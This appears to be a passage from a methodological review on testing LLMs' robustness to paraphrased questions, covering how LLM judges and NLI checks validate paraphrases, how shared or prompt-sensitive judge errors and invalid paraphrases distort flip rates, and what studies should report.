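In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice answers and used it to study LLM judges. They had 39 models answer 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with answer options and once in free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

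All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because models that resemble a good judge are often good themselves. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

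Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that their results on judges are correlations and don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. An experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests a plausible mechanism. They used a judge's own answers as the answer key, so the judge counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

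Neither study tested whether models make the same errors when judging if two texts are equivalent. Judging a paraphrase often takes less factual knowledge than answering an exam question, because the judge is given both texts, so the errors may overlap less. They could also overlap more if the benchmark is well known. Faghih and colleagues note that critics often argue current models were trained on most public test questions. A judge that has memorised the original might treat a paraphrase as complete even after the generator has dropped a condition, and judges from other companies could make the same mistake.

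Adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) cites Kohli's finding that nine leading judges from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Under the usual formula for equally correlated votes, n votes with correlation ρ are worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones, so nine votes are worth two when ρ is about 0.44.

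### How much the judge's own prompt matters

Rewording a judge's prompt can change its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this for 25 judges on 880 items from four evaluation tasks. Each item came with two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" To separate the effect of wording from random variation, the researchers also repeated identical prompts and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across the two wordings.

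| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

The researchers counted a loss of more than 2 points as meaningful. After they allowed for similarities between judges from the same company, only the first two tasks clearly exceeded 2 points. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When they reduced the ratings to high or low, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. This favours a yes-or-no format for paraphrase checks, although a binary verdict can hide changes in how close the decision was.

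One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating to 62.8% of summaries across the two wordings and to 63.0% when the identical prompt was repeated. The judge was so inconsistent on identical prompts that rewording seems to have had almost no effect. The averages in the table therefore leave out results where a judge gave the same rating less than 90% of the time when a prompt was repeated.

JudgeSense is a paraphrase robustness test too, so its rewordings need checking. The researchers used software to confirm that both instructions in a pair allowed the same answers, gave them the same meaning, used vocabulary from the task and weren't near-copies. Nobody independent of the project checked whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs called for the same judgement. All the pairs passed a model-based check, but the researchers dismiss it as circular because it used the generator and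 the equivalence tests. They print the instructions in full, so readers can check them.

In an earlier version of JudgeSense, one invalid rewording asked whether a response contained errors, so "yes" meant the opposite of what it meant in the other instructions. The apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every judge, which helped the researchers trace the problem to the instruction. In any paraphrase test, a rewording that changes almost every model's answer is worth rereading.

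Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger effect. They gave five judge models an original prompt and four rewordings on each of several tasks. When they ran one prompt five times, multi-rater kappa was 0.89. With the five wordings, it averaged 0.40 across the judgements in their main results table, although the paper's text reports a fall to 0.24. One task was close to an equivalence check, since the judges rated from 1 to 5 how far an answer conveyed the same information as a reference. On this task, kappa averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 across the five models.

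Kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, so these low values don't necessarily mean that a yes-or-no judge's verdict often changes with the wording. On yes-or-no tasks, the original prompt's verdict matched the majority verdict of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. On graded scales, it did so in only 44%, partly because no grade had a majority in 41% of cases.

Subasic and colleagues checked their rewordings more thoroughly. Claude 3 Opus wrote them, people reviewed them, and embedding similarity averaged 0.93. Three language models gave the pairs average similarity scores between 79 and 84%, but two of them, GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, were also judges in the experiment. The best evidence comes from three annotators per pair, who rated whether the two prompts required the same task and gave an average score of 76 out of 100.

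Some of the paraphrases could still differ in meaning despite that score. In one example, "Is the response understandable?" becomes a question about whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A response can be understandable without being easy, and the paper suggests that the longer wording may raise the standard. Some of the judges' changed verdicts could therefore be reasonable. But ten people who followed the same reworded instructions still agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, so changes in meaning probably don't explain the whole drop. The comparison is rough because the researchers rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1.

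Neither study tested judges on deciding whether two questions are equivalent, and JudgeSense included no OpenAI models. A tester can fill this gap with a pilot that runs each of two wordings of the judge's prompt twice on the same few hundred candidates.

### Making the checks more independent

The easiest remedy is to use different models as the generator, judge and grader, none of them a target model. If a study has to use a target model in one of these roles, it can report the results with and without that model.

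Choosing a judge from a different model family than the generator avoids self-judging and some of the errors that related models share. It can't remove errors that come from common training data, and strong models may share more errors than weak ones. Two judges from the same company can also differ a lot, as GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini did on GSM8K. But they differed mostly in strictness, and a stricter judge can still miss the same changes in meaning as a more lenient one.

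An NLI classifier, such as a small DeBERTa model trained on labelled sentence pairs, has less in common with a GPT judge than another large chat model does, and it uses no prompt that could affect its verdict. The difference is smaller if the classifier is a fine-tuned language model. Both kinds of check can also miss a single dropped word when the rest of the text is unchanged. Even a coin toss makes errors that are independent of every model's, so the classifier must also be accurate to be useful.

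Rewording the judge's prompt and combining the verdicts reduces the effect of any one wording. On the dataset behind one of Subasic and colleagues' equivalence-like tests, averaging the verdicts from five wordings raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.54. The researchers acknowledge that some of that gain may come simply from asking five times. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes under every wording.

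Only human labels can show whether the checks share errors. A tester who asks people to read only the disagreements will miss the paraphrases that both checks wrongly accepted, so some of the labels have to come from candidates that both accepted. In a large batch like the running example, a tester with 100 such labels could estimate a precision of 93.8% only to within 4.7 percentage points, which is too rough to distinguish it from 97.4%. With 400 labels, the margin would be 2.4 points.

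A set of deliberately invalid paraphrases gives a quicker comparison. If the judge accepts 40% of them and the NLI check accepts 20%, both should accept about 8% if their errors are independent, and 20% if the judge accepts every paraphrase the NLI check accepts. People should write these paraphrases, or at least confirm that each one changes the question's meaning. The changes should resemble the generator's own mistakes, because the two checks might err independently on artificial pairs but still share errors on real ones.

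## How checking errors change the robustness result

A tester calculates the flip rate over all the paraphrases that a check accepted, including the invalid ones it let through. The observed flip rate therefore mixes two rates. If e is the invalid share of the accepted paraphrases, f the flip rate on the valid ones and g the rate at which answers change on the invalid ones, then

observed flip rate = (1 − e) × f + e × g

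The tester wants f, the true flip rate. An audit provides e, which is 1 minus the check's precision. The value of g depends on what is wrong with the paraphrases. Dropping "US" can change the correct answer, but a small shift in emphasis probably won't. The formula has the same form as the one for acceptance rates.

In the invented example of 1,000 candidates, 9.5% of the accepted paraphrases are invalid with the LLM judge alone, and 2.6% if the NLI check must accept them too. Suppose answers change on half of the invalid paraphrases, so g is 0.5. With the judge alone, a strong model that flips on 2% of valid paraphrases will appear to flip on

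0.905 × 0.02 + 0.095 × 0.5 = 0.066

or 6.6%. The table adds a weak model that flips on 20%.

| Invented example | True flip rate | Observed with the judge alone | Observed with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 2% | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| Weak model | 20% | 22.9% | 20.8% |

The error is e × (g − f), so it is largest for models that seldom flip. When the judge is the only check, the strong model's measured flip rate is more than three times its true rate, while the weak model's is only a seventh above its true rate. The weak model therefore appears to flip 3.5 times as often as the strong one, although the true ratio is ten.

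The strong model flips about 15 times on the 760 valid paraphrases the judge accepted and 40 times on the 80 invalid ones. Nearly three quarters of its flips therefore come from paraphrases that changed the question's meaning, although more than 90% of the accepted paraphrases are valid.

Invalid paraphrases can also reverse a ranking, because g differs between models. When a paraphrase changes the question, model A may answer the new question while model B repeats its original answer. Suppose A has a true flip rate of 2% and a g of 0.7, and B has a true flip rate of 4% and a g of 0.3. With the judge as the only check, A would appear to flip on 8.5% of paraphrases and B on 6.5%, so A would look less stable.

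*FormInv* (2026), which presents a method for testing whether models solve reworded maths problems consistently, reports a case where labelling errors changed a ranking of models. An audit of the MathCheck benchmark flagged four mislabelled paraphrases in its 129 groups of problems, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. GPT-4o's answers had matched the incorrect labels, while other models' answers had not.

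Invalid paraphrases can remain even after fairly careful preparation. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) used targeted prompts, automated cleaning and retries, but manual inspection still found paraphrases that had added or lost information. The paper acknowledges that its results reflect the interaction between the paraphrasing model and the answering model.

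### One bad paraphrase or a bad majority

Some studies count questions instead of paraphrases. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested models on yes-or-no questions about medical images, counts a question as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the model's answer. This makes sense for a medical system, where any contradiction could be dangerous, but a single invalid paraphrase can then make a stable model look unstable.

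With five paraphrases per question and independent flips, the strong model in the invented example would have a true flip rate of 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of questions. The measured rate would be 29% with the judge alone and 15% with both checks. The weak model's true rate is 67%, and its measured rate would be 73% with the judge alone and 69% with both checks.

*PSF-Med* also measured disagreement between the answers to all pairs of paraphrases on 500 questions, and this correlated strongly with the flip rate (0.94). Comparing paraphrases only with the original wording, as the flip rate does, therefore made little difference. But the correlation doesn't show that the paraphrases were valid, because the answer to an invalid paraphrase can differ from the answers to the other paraphrases as well as from the answer to the original.

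The mismatch rate that Faghih and colleagues used is less affected by invalid paraphrases, because it compares a model's result for the original wording only with its most common result. One invalid paraphrase out of eight will seldom change the most common result, but several can, especially if they share an error. If the original question is ambiguous and every paraphrase uses the same reading, the most common result may answer a different question from the one the model answered for the original wording.

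### What a second judge did to the GSM8K results

The table gives the GSM8K mismatch rates from Faghih and colleagues for individual models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the only LLM judge and with each of the two second judges added. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from their figures for all 15 models.

| Target model | GPT-4.1-mini alone | With GPT-5.4-mini | With GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
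| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 2.18% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.69% | 2.08% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 2.67% | 1.98% |
| Llama-3 8B | 13.68% | 12.62% | 13.10% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 19.15% | 18.78% |
| Average of the six models that started below 5% | 3.47% | 2.92% | 2.55% |
| Average of the seven models that started above 10% | 15.25% | 15.06% | 15.02% |

Adding GPT-5 lowered the average for the six most stable models by about a quarter and hardly affected the seven least stable ones. The formula predicts this pattern when a stricter check removes invalid paraphrases, but it describes flips on single paraphrases and can't predict the exact change in a mismatch rate.

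Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on how strict the filter is. This holds for their main claim that a model's accuracy can stay almost the same while its results on many individual questions change. The conclusion is less convincing for comparisons between models. GPT-3.5's mismatch rate was 4.8 times GPT-4.1-mini's with the original filter, and 9.5 times with GPT-5 as second judge.

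The second judge also reduced the number of paraphrases per question, which can affect the mismatch rate by itself. The paper's formula includes the original wording in the majority vote, so the original has more influence when there are fewer paraphrases. The majority is also less reliable in a smaller group. But GPT-5.4-mini removed far more paraphrases than GPT-5 did and lowered the stable models' average by less (0.55 points, compared with 0.92), so the number of paraphrases is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

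Faghih's team could test this by randomly removing paraphrases from the original set until each question has as many as in the stricter set. Any remaining difference would come from which paraphrases GPT-5 removed. Without that comparison, the individual changes need some caution, especially as GPT-4.1-mini's drop is only about a dozen questions.

### When a strict filter hides real weaknesses

A strict check can also make the flip rate too low if it mostly rejects unusual wordings. If 200 of the 800 valid candidates in the invented example have unusual wording and few of these pass both checks, the flip rate will include few results from unusual wordings.

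| Valid candidates (invented) | Written | Passed both checks | Strong model's flip rate | Weak model's flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 600 | 570 | 1% | 15% |
| Unusual wording | 200 | 38 | 5% | 35% |
| All valid candidates | 800 | 608 | 2% | 20% |

On the 608 valid paraphrases that passed the check, the strong model flips only 1.3% of the time and the weak model 16.3%. The 16 invalid paraphrases that passed raise the observed rates to 2.5% and 17.1%. These rates make the strong model look slightly less stable than it is and the weak model more stable. Rejecting valid paraphrases lowers the strong model's rate and accepting invalid ones raises it, and the result is close to the true 2% only because these two errors nearly cancel out.

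The two errors affect models differently. Removing invalid paraphrases lowers the strong model's rate by more percentage points than the weak model's. Removing difficult valid ones lowers the weak model's rate more if that model has more trouble with unusual wording. On GSM8K, filtering with GPT-5 lowered the average by 0.9 points for the stable models and 0.2 points for the unstable ones. This suggests that GPT-5 mainly removed invalid paraphrases, although it probably removed some difficult valid ones too.

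Faghih and colleagues describe their results as "conservative lower bounds" because real users' phrasings vary more than the filtered paraphrases. This argument doesn't account for invalid paraphrases, which raise the rate. For the most stable models on GSM8K, the rates with the original filter may well be too high.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, show that a high acceptance rate can come from paraphrases that change little of the wording. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions kept their meaning, and also scored how varied the paraphrases were. The judge accepted 98.7% of Qwen3 8B's paraphrases, but only 5% of them were highly varied. It accepted 96.4% of DeepSeek-V3's own paraphrases, and 55% of them were highly varied. A tester who chose the generator by acceptance rate alone would get mostly near-copies.

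Some evidence from a related task also suggests that LLM filters remove difficult items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) studied tests in which a model has to prefer one of two nearly identical sentences. It compared accuracy on all the pairs, on those that native speakers supported and on those that an LLM filter did not flag, and found that the LLM filter made the tests easier. But in an exploratory comparison with human judgements, the margin of error for a panel of LLM judges included no difference. The task also differs enough from paraphrase checking that the result is only a reason to look for the same effect there.

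### Keeping paraphrases because they changed an answer

A robustness benchmark is more useful for finding weaknesses if it concentrates on questions that models answer inconsistently. But invalid paraphrases also cause inconsistent answers, so selecting these questions increases the share of invalid paraphrases in the benchmark.

*RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) started with 31,610 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote one paraphrase of every question. Llama 3.1 8B answered the original and both paraphrases, each with the answer options in eight orders. Choi counted a wording as fully correct if Llama chose the right answer in all eight orders. He kept the 10,274 questions (32.5%) with one or two fully correct wordings.

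The paper describes no separate check that the paraphrases kept their meaning. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of the original questions had an invalid paraphrase and that 70% of those met the selection rule. They would make up 0.05 × 0.70 / 0.325 = 10.8% of the benchmark, more than twice their original share. With other figures, their share would still rise whenever an invalid paraphrase makes inconsistent answers more likely.

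The selection also makes Llama 3.1 8B look worse than other models. Choi measures consistency with XParaCon, which is based on how much a model's accuracy varies across the three wordings of a question. Llama had the lowest score of the ten models on both general knowledge and maths. Even Mistral 7B scored higher, although its maths accuracy was only 34%, compared with Llama's 74%. We should largely expect Llama to score low, because its inconsistent answers determined which questions are in the test. Claude had the highest score on both subjects, but it wrote a third of the wordings, which may have helped it.

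Choi then trained Llama to paraphrase a question before answering it, and its XParaCon score on general knowledge rose from 2.19 to 2.63. Some of this gain may be real, since Mistral and Qwen models also improved on general knowledge after the same training. But the test used questions that Llama had answered inconsistently before this training, so almost any change to the model could make it more consistent on them. A fairer test would also include questions selected without looking at Llama's answers.

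Yu and colleagues built the selection into the generator by training Qwen2.5 3B with rewards in two stages. The first stage rewarded paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 judged equivalent, with larger rewards for more varied wording. The second rewarded a paraphrase only if it also made a target model answer wrongly. DeepSeek-V3 graded those answers against the original question's reference answer.

If the generator drops a condition from a question and the judge doesn't notice, the generator can earn the full reward when the target model correctly answers the changed question. The training can't distinguish this from a valid paraphrase that exposes a weakness. Zinkovich and colleagues had the same difficulty when searching for failures in image models.

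DeepSeek-V3 accepted 80.4% of the generator's paraphrases after the first stage and 87.5% after the second. The generator may have become better at preserving meaning, or it may have learned which changes the judge misses. Human labels from both stages could help distinguish the two, but the paper gives them only for the finished generator. On a sample of 100 TruthfulQA questions, people accepted 83% of its paraphrases. If that sample is representative, at least 4.5% of all paraphrases passed the judge but changed the question.

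How much this matters depends on the target model. GPT-5 failed on 40 of the 645 TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly, or 6.2%. If 4.5% of the paraphrases of those 645 questions were invalid but accepted, and half of them changed GPT-5's answer, invalid paraphrases would account for about 14 of the 40 failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed on 55% of its questions, the same calculation gives 5 or 6 of the 136 failures. Because the human sample had only 100 questions, the true gap between the judge and people could be zero or more than twice the measured gap.

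Yu and colleagues argue that the failures reflect real instability, not changed meaning, which is probably true of most of the weaker models' failures. Part of their evidence is that the paraphrases that caused failures were about as long and as grammatically complex as those that didn't. This makes length and grammar unlikely explanations, but it isn't evidence about meaning, since dropping one word can change a question's meaning while barely affecting its length or complexity. Having people read the paraphrases that caused GPT-5's failures would be more informative, because the selection concentrates invalid paraphrases there.

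### Why the target models' answers can't validate the paraphrases

Lunardi and colleagues took the steady rise in different answers as evidence that their paraphrases were equivalent to the originals. They reasoned that an erratic pattern could have meant the paraphrases had changed the task.

But very different sets of paraphrases can produce the same pattern. Suppose one model has a true flip rate of 5% and all the paraphrases are valid. Another has a true flip rate of only 2%, but 6.25% of its paraphrases are invalid and half of those change its answer. Its observed flip rate is

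0.9375 × 0.02 + 0.0625 × 0.5 = 0.05

or 5% as well. If flips are independent, both models give a single answer to 95% of questions after one paraphrase and to 77% after five. In the study, the average was between about 70 and 85% after five. Reversing the order of the paraphrases would make no difference in either case, as long as the generator's mistakes are spread evenly over the five positions. Average accuracy would also be the same on the first and fifth paraphrases.

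Using a model's answers to check the paraphrases it is being tested on is circular. A changed answer shows a weakness in the model only if the paraphrase is valid, and the tester can't judge validity from the answers without already knowing how often the model changes its answer on valid paraphrases.

Equal average accuracy is also weak evidence because six of the 34 models in the study had an average accuracy of 0.24, about what guessing would give on four options. Such models would probably score the same on any wording, so including them brings the averages for the first and fifth paraphrases closer together.

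Choi makes a similar argument for RoParQ, citing Llama's consistent accuracy across the three wordings. On general knowledge, Llama scored 78.5% on the originals, 77.0% on Gemini's paraphrases and 79.2% on Claude's. On maths, however, it scored 59.7% on the originals and 53.8% on Gemini's paraphrases. These may have been harder or more often invalid, and the accuracy figures can't show which.

Lunardi's generator prompt may have caused a problem that can't be detected from the answers. The prompt instructs GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", but the task in HellaSwag, which supplied 28% of the paraphrases, is to choose the best continuation of an unfinished text. If GPT-4o mini finishes the text, the target model has to continue something already complete. A person would notice this by reading a few examples.

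### Using flips to find invalid paraphrases

Flips can't validate a paraphrase, but they are a good guide to which paraphrases people should read. In the invented example with the judge alone, the strong model produces about 55 flips. One person could read those pairs in less than twenty minutes and find the roughly 40 that come from invalid paraphrases. Removing them lowers the observed flip rate from 6.6% to 1.9%, close to the true 2%.

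This is much more precise than solving the formula for f, which gives

f = (observed flip rate − e × g) / (1 − e)

An audit of 400 accepted paraphrases would estimate e only to within about 2.9 percentage points. Even if the tester knew that g was exactly 0.5, the estimate of f could range from about 0.4% to 3.5%.

The tester should mix in a similar number of paraphrases that didn't change the answer, so that the annotators don't know which pairs are suspect.

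*FormInv* narrows the search further by flagging paraphrases on which most models fail. In the MathCheck audit, the threshold was two thirds of a panel of four models. A paraphrase that almost every model gets wrong may be invalid, but it may also be valid and difficult. Removing a valid one automatically would hide a weakness that the models share. The rule also misses invalid paraphrases that affect only one or two models. It is safer for people to reread the flagged paraphrases and decide which to remove.

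### What to report

Readers can judge how much checking errors affect a flip rate if the study reports the following:

1. The criterion of equivalence, in the same words that the judge and the annotators received, with a few borderline pairs and the verdict on each.
2. The full prompts for the generator and the judge, the version of every model and any other role it played, such as target or grader.
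3. The formula and threshold behind each score. For an NLI classifier, this includes whether the softmax covers the neutral label and how the tester combined the two directions.
4. The acceptance rate of each check, the number of paraphrases per question before and after checking, and the number of questions that dropped out.
5. The cross-table of the two checks' verdicts, preferably for each kind of rewording.
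6. The human audit, including how the researchers chose the pairs, how many they had accepted and rejected, and how often annotators agreed. Precision, recall and the false-acceptance rate each need a margin of error. If the study uses the audit to correct a judge's acceptance rate, the margin should also reflect the limited number of labelled pairs, as Lee and colleagues recommend.
7. The flip rate of every target model under at least two levels of strictness, on the same questions and with the same number of paraphrases per question.

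The last item also needs a baseline for chance. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) measured how much a question-answering system's answers changed when its document collection changed, then subtracted the disagreement between repeated runs with no change. It recommends reporting raw agreement, the corrected difference and results for individual questions. Researchers testing paraphrases can make the same correction by running the original wording twice. They can also publish every accepted paraphrase with the target models' answers, so that others can reread the cases where an answer flipped.
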